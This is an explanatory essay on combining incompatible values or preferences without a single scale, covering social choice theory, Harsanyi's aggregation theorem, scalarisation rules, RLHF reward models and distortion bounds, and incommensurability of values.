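# Combining incompatible values without a single scale

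## Preferences, values and the problem of combining them

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual members' rankings of options into a ranking, or at least a decision, for the group. The options might be candidates, budgets, laws, or ways of managing a river that supplies two towns. The theory grew out of work on voting and welfare economics. Its most famous result, which Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, is that no procedure for producing a group ranking meets all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

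Philosophers have used the same methods for a problem that a single person can face. Someone who cares about both equality and freedom may find that one policy is better for equality and another for freedom. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel 2024) treats each value as though it were a person with preferences, so that weighing two values has the same form as settling a dispute between two people. The parallel is limited because, unlike a value, a person who does badly in the settlement can refuse to cooperate.

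Economists and engineers usually combine rankings by scoring each option for each agent, giving each agent a weight, and adding the weighted scores into a single total for each option. The option with the highest total wins. This is sensible when somebody can defend the weights. When the agents can't agree on weights, or some of them deny that any weights could be right, the group needs another way to decide.

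### Resources, facts and values

Many conflicts come from competing interests rather than different values. Two heirs may want the same house but agree about everything else. *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions* (2000), a set of three negotiation studies, distinguishes such conflicts of interest from "intellective" conflicts, which have a right answer, and "evaluative" conflicts, in which the parties disagree about what is good or right.

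*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example of a pure conflict over facts. Ann and Bob would each get utility 30 from a reform if the world is one way and −70 if it is the other. They want the same things and differ only about how likely each state is, and more evidence could in principle bring them together.

Evidence and money both do much less to resolve a conflict over values. An employer can often settle a dispute with an overworked employee by raising her pay. In *Between a rock and a hard place*, Illes (2021) contrasts this with an employer who offers a Muslim employee a higher salary if she stops wearing her hijab at work. She is likely to be outraged, because the offer puts a price on something she regards as a matter of principle. Illes cites mediation success rates of 70% for resource conflicts and about 50% for conflicts of ideology.

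Experiments point the same way. In the 2000 studies, people negotiating about interests made more trade-offs and reached higher joint outcomes than people negotiating about facts or values, even though they were more inclined to think that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Harinck and Druckman (2017), in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, found generally lower joint outcomes for value conflicts among 127 negotiating pairs, but the pattern reversed when the negotiators first affirmed something good about the other side. (A joint outcome is normally both sides' points added together, so the yardstick itself takes a common scale for granted.)

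The boundary between the kinds is less sharp than this suggests. Illes reports experiments in which people saw less common ground when researchers framed the same disagreement as one about values rather than resources. Parties can also clash over values without holding opposed ones. *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022) describes two parties who must decide how to develop an urban area. Both may care about tradition and sustainability, and still fight because each puts a different one first. Weights are supposed to express such differences in priority.

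### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

A preference is a comparison an agent makes between two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) classes it as an evaluation, unlike a belief about a matter of fact. A ranking collects an agent's comparisons over a whole set of options. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe a ranking as a completed questionnaire with one question per pair, so five options require ten questions. The answers show the order of the options but not how strong the preferences are. Someone who ranks tea above coffee may care a great deal or hardly at all.

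The basic relation is "at least as good as", because we can use it to define every other comparison between two options. X is better than Y if X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X. They are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are unranked, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good.

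*Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) uses definitions of this form and gives an everyday case where the last distinction matters. Many elections let voters rank only some of the candidates. Vote counters can treat the candidates a voter leaves off as tied below everyone she ranked, or as not compared with anybody. Her ballot counts against those candidates only if they are treated as tied.

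Transitivity means that whenever X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, X also ranks at least as high as Z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water. The encyclopedia illustrates what can go wrong without transitivity with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. A dealer offers her C for her A, then B for her C, then A for her B. She accepts each trade and ends up with her original stamp, having paid thirty cents.

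A ranking is complete if, for any two options, at least one is ranked at least as high as the other. A drinker who can compare every wine on a list with every other, ties allowed, has a complete ranking of those wines. Economists usually assume completeness, but many choices don't require it. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no reason to rank the other four. A transitive ranking that may be incomplete is called a quasi-ordering.

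More thought or information may close a gap in only one way, or the agent may be able to close it in several ways. Some gaps may never close. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options and the same number for equally good ones. If a shopper takes three apples and four oranges when she could have afforded five apples and two oranges, the first bundle gets the higher number. The number only has to reflect the order of the options and, as Wang (2025) explains in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, need not measure any inner sensation.

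*Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, includes the standard theorem that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. The easy half of the theorem, that a utility function implies a complete and transitive ranking, causes trouble. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so anyone who gives every option a single number ranks every pair, including pairs she had no idea how to rank.

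### Equally good, or unranked?

A tie and a gap look alike at first because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. The standard way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly and ask whether she now prefers it.

Someone choosing between two ten-pound notes won't mind which she gets, but if one comes with an extra penny, she will take that one. The student in a famous case of Sartre's, which Wang retells, can join the Free French and fight the Nazis or stay at home with his elderly mother, and he finds neither option better. If he learns that he would be a little more use to the Free French than he had thought, fighting becomes a slightly better option than it was, but he still can't decide.

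Suppose neither X nor Y is better than the other, and X+ is slightly better than X. If X and Y were equally good, X+ would be better than Y by transitivity. So if X+ is not better than Y, X and Y are not equally good, and they are therefore unranked. A small improvement to one of two unranked options can leave them unranked.

van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, show exactly how much transitivity this needs: whatever is better than X must also be better than anything equally good as X. They also show that a small worsening would serve just as well, and so would a neutral change. Their example of the last is a music lover who enjoys two Bob Dylan concerts equally and has no preference between the first concert and a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*. She does, however, prefer the second concert to the opera. If her ties chain together, the first concert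 and the opera can't be equally good, or the second concert would be equally good as the opera too.

Philosophers still argue over whether such cases reveal real gaps or only ignorance about which option is better. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) showed that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness by watching what an agent chooses, so the distinction doesn't rest on introspection alone.

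When a group has to choose between two tied plans, a small concession added to either one is enough to decide, but when the plans are unranked, negotiators can add several concessions without reaching a decision.

### Rules for a group

The least controversial rule for a group is the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, so should the group. If all three flatmates would rather eat Thai food than pizza, they shouldn't order pizza.

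An option is Pareto-efficient when no other option would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This is a weak requirement. If everybody wants more cake, any division that uses up the whole cake is Pareto-efficient, including the one that gives all of it to one person.

Scalarisation goes much further by turning the assessments of several agents or values into one number per option, which then ranks all the options. Wolfert (2026), in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, gives a simple example in which a project brings A a benefit of €1 million and has a negative impact of €1 million on B, so the sum is zero. The sum is correct, but it doesn't show that B accepts the project or that a million euros matters equally to both. Wolfert accepts the use of numbers but defends a different way of arriving at them.

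Both approaches appear in a study of liver transplants that Wang describes. When a donor's liver becomes available, someone must decide how far it may travel. Sharing livers more widely gives sicker patients a better chance of a transplant, but longer journeys carry risks for the organ and cost more. One candidate rule uses scalarisation, ranking every patient in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance.

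Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules and compared them on several separate outcomes, including total deaths, unequal access between regions, and transport distance. They identified the rules that some other rule beat on these outcomes and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

### Two agents and five options

A small example shows the limits of the Pareto principle. Agents 1 and 2 share a system and must choose one of five options, of which D is the status quo.

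| Option | Utility for agent 1 | Utility for agent 2 | Pareto principle ranks it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | nothing |
| Q | 4 | 4 | S and D |
| R | 0 | 10 | nothing |
| S | 3 | 3 | D |
| D | 2 | 2 | nothing |

The numbers in the table are each agent's own utility. Suppose they form what Hedden and Nebel call an interval scale, on which ratios of differences are meaningful, as they are for degrees Celsius. Then agent 1 gains three times as much in going from Q to P (six units) as in going from D to Q (two units). But we can't tell from the table whether that six-unit gain is larger or smaller than the four units agent 2 would lose in going from Q to P, because the two agents' units are unrelated.

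The five options form ten pairs. Both agents prefer Q to S and S to D, and therefore Q to D, so the Pareto principle ranks Q above S above D. The agents disagree about the other seven pairs. Agent 1 puts P first and R last, and agent 2 does the opposite, so the principle leaves both P and R unranked against every other option. The Pareto-efficient options are P, Q and R.

The table shows that these gaps in the ranking are not ties. S is better than D for both agents, so if P and D were equally good, S would have to be better than P. But the Pareto principle does not rank S above P, nor does it rank Q above P, even though Q improves on S.

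Adding up the numbers would close all seven gaps. With equal weights, P and R score 10, Q scores 8, S scores 6 and D scores 4, so P beats Q. Doubling agent 2's numbers would represent the same preferences equally well, but Q would then beat P by 12 to 10. The Pareto comparisons would stay the same, because they depend only on how each agent ranks the options.

A group should sometimes go beyond the Pareto principle. Wang points out that a Pareto comparison across several objectives cannot rank preventing the Holocaust above having a piece of cake. Likewise, if agent 2's zero meant starvation and agent 1's extra six units meant a nicer view, most people would want the group to rank Q above P.

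Whoever does so, however, makes a moral judgement that neither agent's ranking contains. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) similarly conclude that when people's own preferences are incomplete, any procedure that produces a complete ranking of their well-being requires a substantive normative choice about the gaps.

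Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, instead follow the economist Amartya Sen in proposing that a partial ranking can guide decisions on matters such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. In the example, a partial ranking rules out S and D, since neither makes sense while Q is available. That leaves P, Q and R, with no agreed order among them. The agents can't decline to choose, because if they do nothing they stay at D, which both of them like less than Q. This leaves open what a group may do with the options it hasn't ranked.

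## How values are put on a single scale, and what that requires

Many people use weighted sums because they are convenient. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that a rational group that respects its members' preferences must use them.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument is about lotteries, which give each of several outcomes some probability. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, requires an agent's ranking of lotteries to be complete and transitive. It also requires independence and continuity, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) illustrate with food in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Independence means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives her an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a flip of the same coin that gives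 her a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Continuity means that if she prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate, some weighting of the coin makes a flip between an apple and chocolate exactly as good to her as a banana for certain.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Her ranking of lotteries determines the utilities except for the zero point and the unit, so they form an interval scale. Suppose the numbers in the five-option table are utilities of this kind. Agent 1 assigns 2 to D, 4 to Q and 10 to P, so agent 1 is indifferent between Q for certain and a lottery with a 25% chance of P and a 75% chance of D.

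Harsanyi's theorem has three premises, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out as follows:

- Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies expected utility theory.
- The group's ranking satisfies it too.
- The group respects unanimity. If everyone finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, so does the group, and if someone also finds A better, the group ranks A higher.

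It follows that the group must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

To see why, compare S with a coin flip between Q and D. S is worth 3 to each agent. Q is worth 4 to each and D is worth 2, so the coin flip has an expected value of 3 for each agent. Both agents are therefore indifferent between S and the coin flip, and by unanimity so is the group. The group also follows expected utility theory, so its utility for the coin flip is halfway between its utilities for Q and D. S must therefore lie halfway between Q and D on the group's scale.

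The same reasoning applies to lotteries at any odds. The group's utility can depend only on the agents' utilities, and when a lottery mixes those in some proportion, it must mix the group's utility in the same proportion. Only a linear function does that, so the group's utility is a multiple of agent 1's utility plus a multiple of agent 2's, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Unanimity rules out negative multiples.

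The theorem doesn't determine the multiples. A group satisfies all three premises whether it gives agent 1 nine-tenths of the weight or one-tenth. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, calls the weights "almost arbitrary" unless someone first chooses which utility functions represent the individuals' preferences. Danan also describes a stronger theorem that Philippe Mongin proved in 1994. It concerns a rule that gives a group ranking for every possible set of individual utility functions, and it requires the ranking of two options to depend only on the utilities that individuals give those two. The weights must then be the same for every such set, and they must be equal if the rule ignores which individual has which utility function. But equal weights mean something only after somebody has chosen a unit of utility for each agent, and that choice is an interpersonal comparison.

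All three premises have critics. Greaves notes that someone who thinks equality matters for its own sake has a principled reason to reject unanimity over lotteries, and that several authors doubt whether a group's ranking must follow expected utility theory. Completeness is also an assumption, and related theorems that drop it produce a range of weights instead of a single set.

### Do the utilities measure well-being?

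Harsanyi thought the theorem justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen disagreed, and John Weymark later stated the disagreement precisely.

Their objection is that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people rank gambles. Agent 1's utility for Q is a quarter of the way from D to P. Q may give agent 1 a quarter of the extra well-being that P would. But it may give only a tenth, and agent 1 may be cautious enough to want a 25% chance of P before giving up a certain Q. The utilities would be the same in both cases, so in the second case adding them up would count caution as if it were well-being.

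Weymark argues that the addition in Harsanyi's theorem comes from a convenient choice of scale and has no ethical significance. If we replace each agent's utilities with, say, their cubes, the new numbers still put all the options and lotteries in the same order. The group's ranking also stays the same, but its formula is no longer a sum of the agents' numbers.

Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to evaluate policies with these utilities while refusing to call them welfare, which he described as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks this reply misses Sen's point but that Harsanyi was right. Before decision theory, she argues, nobody had settled what it meant for one improvement in a person's life to be twice as large as another. "Well-being" could have referred to any of several quantities, and Harsanyi picked one. If so, the utilities can't be an inaccurate measure of some separate,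 exact quantity, because there was no such quantity.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give a formal reply that doesn't depend on what words mean. They assume a utilitarian observer who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up well-being, on any measure Sen chooses, and who can extend this ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. The observer then has two formulas for the same ranking, one that adds up well-being and one that adds up weighted utilities. If the outcomes are varied enough, the formulas can agree only if each person's utility scale is a linear rescaling of her well-being scale. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

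This is a good answer to someone who accepts the assumption about lotteries. Sen could still say that adding up well-being under certainty doesn't commit anyone to Harsanyi's conditions under uncertainty. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark considered another reply, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark conceded that it pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not accept that it settled the normative question.

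For a group that has to choose, the missing weights are the more serious problem, and the two sides nearly agree about them. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, and Fleurbaey and Mongin say they do not derive equal weights either.

### The option that no weights select

Suppose the group finds a way to agree on weights, w for agent 1 and 1 − w for agent 2. P then scores 10w and R scores 10(1 − w). Q scores 4 whatever w is, because both agents give it 4. At least one agent has a weight of one half or more, so P or R always scores at least 5. Q therefore never wins, even though it is Pareto-efficient.

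Changing the units doesn't help. Doubling agent 2's numbers puts Q ahead of P, but it puts R further ahead still.

A graph shows why, with agent 1's utility on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical axis. Options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The option with the highest sum is the last one this line touches as it moves outwards. P is at (10, 0), R is at (0, 10), and Q, at (4, 4), lies below the straight line that joins them, so the moving line always passes Q before it reaches the farther of P and R. If Q were worth 6 to each agent, it would lie above the line joining P and R and would have the highest sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

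*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that if we plot the Pareto-efficient options as a curve, a weighted sum can never give the highest score to an option where the curve bends inwards.

In this example, equal weights produce a tie between P and R, the two most one-sided options, rather than a compromise. A slightly larger weight for agent 1 selects P, agent 2's worst option, and a slightly smaller one selects R, agent 1's worst. If the agents negotiate over the weights, they are therefore negotiating over which of them gets everything.

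A defender of Harsanyi can answer that Q should lose, since a coin flip between P and R gives each agent an expected value of 5. That is a fair point if both agents would accept the flip and its result.

### Other ways to reach a single number

A weighted sum is one kind of scalarisation. The worst-off rule scores each option by the utility of whichever agent does worse. Another family of rules ranks options by how close they are to an ideal point where every agent gets her best result, here (10, 10). The table gives the scores, using straight-line distance for the last row.

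| Rule | P | Q | R | S | D | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | R |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | P and R tie |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | P |
| Utility of the worse-off agent | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Q |
| Distance to the ideal point (lower is better) | 10 | 8.5 | 10 | 9.9 | 11.3 | Q |

Both alternatives select Q, as does Nash's bargaining solution, which multiplies the agents' gains over the status quo. So a single number can favour a compromise, but these rules have drawbacks of their own.

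The worst-off rule requires comparing levels, such as whether agent 1's 4 is more or less than agent 2's 4. If we added 5 to all of agent 1's numbers, they would still represent the same preferences. But R would then give the agents 5 and 10, while Q would give them 9 and 4, so the rule would select R. The change would not affect how a weighted sum ranks the options, since it would raise every option's score by the same amount. The worst-off rule also violates independence, as Danan points out. It ranks D above P, but reverses that order when we mix each with an even chance of R.

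The ideal-point rule has the opposite weakness. Adding a constant to an agent's utilities doesn't change the ranking, because the ideal point moves too, but doubling agent 2's utilities makes R the closest option. Analysts often deal with this by rescaling every agent's utilities to run from 0 for her worst option to 1 for her best. The result then depends on which other options are on the list. Adding a sixth option worth 30 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2 would shrink the gaps between agent 1's other options enough to move R ahead of Q, even though neither agent's view of Q or R has changed. The result also depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the two shortfalls from the ideal point instead of measuring in a straight line, the rule becomes a sum with equal weights, and P and R tie for first place.

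Some people would reject every weight, perhaps because they hold that no gain in convenience can make up for any loss of safety, however small. They compare options by safety first and use convenience only to break ties. This strict priority ordering is also called lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing later letters only when the earlier ones match.

When there are finitely many options, putting a large enough weight on one value has the same effect as giving it strict priority. *VSPO* (2026), a paper on controlling the behaviour of AI models, proves this for the top choice. In the five-option example, giving agent 1 strict priority ranks the options P, Q, S, D, R. Multiplying agent 1's utilities by five and adding agent 2's gives these options scores of 50, 24, 18, 12 and 10 respectively, so the order is the same.

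This stops working when both quantities can vary continuously. Suppose safety can take any value from 0 to 1, and each level of safety has a convenient option and an inconvenient one. A utility function has to give the convenient option a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels of safety can't overlap, because both options at a higher level rank above both options at a lower one. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, so each level of safety would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such utility function can exist.

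Completeness and transitivity don't guarantee a utility function when the set of options is infinite. A strict priority ordering meets both conditions, but on some infinite sets no utility function can represent it. Such an ordering also violates the continuity condition of expected utility theory. If even a small loss of safety outweighs everything else, no chance of that loss is low enough to be worth taking for convenience.

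A single score meant to enforce a priority ordering can fail to do so. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that learns to produce scientific ideas from a checklist of five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. The reward is meant to follow a strict hierarchy. It counts only the primary items if an idea meets at least four of them, and otherwise counts all nine. An idea that meets every primary item therefore gets at most 5, while one that meets three primary items and all the secondary ones gets 7.

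### Learning one scale from people who disagree

Language model developers rarely choose the weights on different values by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The standard fitting method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that everyone shares one underlying set of utilities, and that people choose the better response more often when the difference in utility is larger.

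The comparisons come from many people who want different things, so the fitted numbers have to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if the developer samples pairs evenly, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others.

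Suppose half of a crowd ranks the five options in the example as agent 1 does, half ranks them as agent 2 does, and each option is scored by how many others it beats. P gets 4 from the first half and 0 from the second, R gets 0 and 4, and Q gets 3 from each. Q therefore wins by 6 to 4, although no weighted sum of the agents' utilities would select it. Q wins only because the list includes S and D, which everyone ranks below Q. If people compare just P, Q and R, all three tie. How the reward model ranks Q against P therefore depends on which other responses the developer happened to include.

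The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. A minority badly need the information. Mentioning the grant has the higher average benefit, but most comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it. No method that learns only from such comparisons can fix this in general, because populations with different average utilities can produce the same comparisons. People also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as they do in elections that use the Borda count.

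The same thing happens when the disagreement is between two values. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data gave the harmful answer the higher score 4% of the time, but was useless at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both kinds of data did so 25% of the time. They cut this to 13% by having the model estimate a spread of scores for each response and judging the response by the low end, so that it did badly if either group of raters would object to it. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two percentage points.

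*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the results can get. It describes the reward model as representing a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's comparisons. Its measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any method could achieve to the average utility a given method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people may get as little as half the average utility that was possible.

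Distortion depends on β, which describes how reliably people's comparisons follow their own utilities. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. At β = 5, someone who gives one response 1 and another 0 picks the better one more than 99% of the time. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ) / (1 − e⁻ᵝ),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5.

The proof uses a small minority who get utility 1 from one response and nothing from the rest, and a majority who get a tiny benefit from every response except that one. Even a very strong preference can only show up in a comparison as a near-certain choice, so many weak preferences can cancel out a few very strong ones. Gölz and colleagues choose the sizes of the two groups so that every pair of responses splits the population evenly. The data then look like coin flips and don't show that one response is worth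 2.5 times as much as the others on average.

RLHF does worse than this minimum. When the developer also requires the trained model to stay close to the original, as is normal, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback always achieves the minimum. It looks for a random mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote, instead of giving each response a score. Gölz and colleagues add that the leaderboard Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of model to users' votes, so the top-ranked AI system may not serve users best on average.

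The latest work avoids part of the problem by giving different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to many overlapping groups of users. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, its method had a distortion of 1.08 for the group it served worst, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite that the system is free to serve, the distortion for that group approaches the perfect value of 1.

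This helps when each person can have a different outcome, as with coffee or chatbots. The original bound still applies when everyone has to live with the same outcome, as when two towns share a river. Distortion is also a ratio of average utilities, so it assumes that one person's 0.5 is worth the same as another's. It measures how far a method falls short on a common scale, but can't be used to determine whether such a scale exists.

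*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that preference data record what people choose but not why. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way round, a reward model treats this as a difference in taste, like a disagreement about coffee, even though each side has reasons that the other might come to accept.

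### Is a scalar reward enough?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to get as much reward as possible over time. The reward is normally a single number at each step. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in "Reward is enough" that maximising such a reward could account for all of intelligence. They answered concerns about competing goals by arguing that one number can represent weighted combinations of goals, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They saw methods for handling several objectives as solutions to special cases, and thought a solution to the general problem would cover those too.

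Vamplew and colleagues replied that a list of rewards is the more general case, since a single reward is a list with one entry. They pointed to the options that weighted sums can't reach and to priority orderings that no single number can represent. They also argued that keeping objectives separate has a practical benefit, because an agent that has learned about each one can adapt at once when priorities change, while an agent that has only seen the total has to learn again. They accepted, however, that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation.

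A scalar rule doesn't have to be a weighted sum, and the worst-off rule selects Q, so the point about weighted sums is weaker than it looks. But such rules cause trouble in reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards over time. Suppose a system gives agent 1 ten units on Monday and agent 2 ten units on Tuesday. Scoring each day by the agent who does worse gives a total of zero, while scoring the two days together gives ten. Bowling and colleagues show that rewards can add up to the right total if the reward at each step equals the change in the value of the whole history so far. Whoever computes the reward may then have to remember everything that has happened.

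Most systems use a simpler kind of reward, a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One example is an agent that should turn left at one of two junctions and right at the other, but may choose which. A reward that makes both plans optimal has to make left and right equally good at each junction, so turning left twice is also optimal.

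Bowling and colleagues showed that a suitable Markov reward exists exactly when the agent's goals satisfy the four conditions of expected utility theory and a fifth about time. Roughly, the fifth condition is that adding the same first step to two possible futures may weaken the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step. The theorem has been formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

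Anyone who thinks a scalar reward is not enough can now be asked which condition they reject, and people who want limits as well as goals can answer that they reject independence. Suppose a driverless taxi must keep its average risk at or below 1. The fast route has speed 8 and risk 2, and the slow route has speed 5 and risk 1, so the taxi should take the slow one. Now suppose there is an even chance that the taxi will stay parked, with no speed and no risk, whichever route it chooses. The fast route's average risk falls to 1, which is within the limit, and its average speed of 4 beats the slow route's 2.5, so the taxi should choose the fast one. Adding the same chance of staying parked to both routes has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

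*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also argues that no scalar reward can make a random choice better than every fixed plan. If the taxi can only take the fast route or stay parked, the best it can do within the limit is to choose between them at random, driving half the time. But an agent that maximises expected scalar reward never needs to randomise, because some fixed plan always does at least as well.

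Defenders of scalar reward can call a limit that behaves like this a bad way to state a goal, and argue that someone who cares about risk should assign it a weight in the reward. That seems reasonable for energy use, but much less so when the limit protects a person who never agreed to that weight.

Some researchers have built systems with several rewards. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate reward model for each objective from people's comparisons and trains a set of policies on all the reward models together. The objectives stay separate during training, but somebody still has to choose a policy from the set.

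Of the five conditions, completeness matters most for a group like the one choosing among P, Q and R. Bowling and colleagues say that justice and mercy may not meet it, because some philosophers think we can't compare the two.

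## Why some values resist a common scale

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none of which matters only as a means to another. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas who did the most to popularize it, thought liberty and equality were two such values, and that a society often has to give up some of one to get more of the other. A monist might reply that both matter only because they make people happier, in which case happiness could serve as a common scale.

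Pluralism doesn't rule out a common scale, because a pluralist can think a certain amount of liberty is worth a certain amount of equality. Someone who denies this thinks the two are incommensurable, meaning they have no common unit. The term comes from geometry. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, yet the diagonal is longer. In the same way, we might be able to rank two options even if we can't measure the difference between them.

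Saying that some options have no ranking at all goes further than saying that their values share no common scale. Philosophers often use one word for both ideas, and Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that it covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls options "incommensurable" when they are unranked, and "incomparable" only when no positive relation of any kind holds between them. Some philosophers think that two options can be unranked and still be comparable.

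*Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles, 2007) shows that people can sometimes rank options without a common unit for measuring them. A university department wants to hire someone who is good at both research and teaching. If candidate A is much better than B at research and only slightly worse at teaching, most members of the department will put A first, although nobody has a unit for converting teaching into research. If A is much better at research but much worse at teaching, they may be unable to rank the two.

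Different values may not even be measurable on the same kind of scale. Hedden and Nebel suggest that it might make sense to call one pleasure twice as great as another, while experiences of beauty can only be ranked. To combine the two, we would have to ignore some of what we know about pleasure or make up numbers for beauty. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that no method of combining values on such different scales into a complete ranking meets a set of plausible conditions. Hedden and Nebel think the theorem relies on too strict a view of measurement, so they don't conclude that overall rankings are impossible.

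Regret is poor evidence that two options are unranked. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream may still be sorry to miss the chocolate, since more vanilla doesn't replace it.

### The small-improvement argument

The test that separates ties from gaps in a ranking also serves as an argument that gaps exist. In a version by the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The argument has three premises:

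- Neither career is better than the other.
- A slightly improved legal career, perhaps with higher pay, is better than the original legal career.
- The improved legal career is not better than the musical one.

As with Sartre's student, it follows that the two original careers are unranked rather than equally good. Few people dispute the second premise, since we can pick any improvement we like. But the other two premises describe how the comparison seems to someone who finds it hard, and she could be wrong.

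Piggins and Salles discuss an example by the philosopher John Broome that illustrates the disagreement. Imagine a long line of churches, from a plain chapel to St Peter's in Rome, each slightly more impressive than the one before. The chapel is less impressive than Stonehenge, and St Peter's is more impressive. Broome thinks there is no definite answer for some churches in between, such as Salisbury Cathedral. If Salisbury Cathedral were exactly as impressive as Stonehenge, every church after it in the line would be more impressive than Stonehenge, and every church before it would be less impressive. Only one church would then lie between the two groups. The range of unclear cases seems wider than that, and philosophers have four main accounts of why.

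The simplest explanation is that each church is more impressive than Stonehenge, less impressive or exactly as impressive, but we can't always tell which. Wang rejects this explanation, arguing that Sartre's student would be torn even if he could predict exactly how much he would help the Free French and how his mother would fare. The example shows that the student doesn't just lack facts about the consequences, but he might still not know how much each consequence matters, so ignorance could still explain why he is torn.

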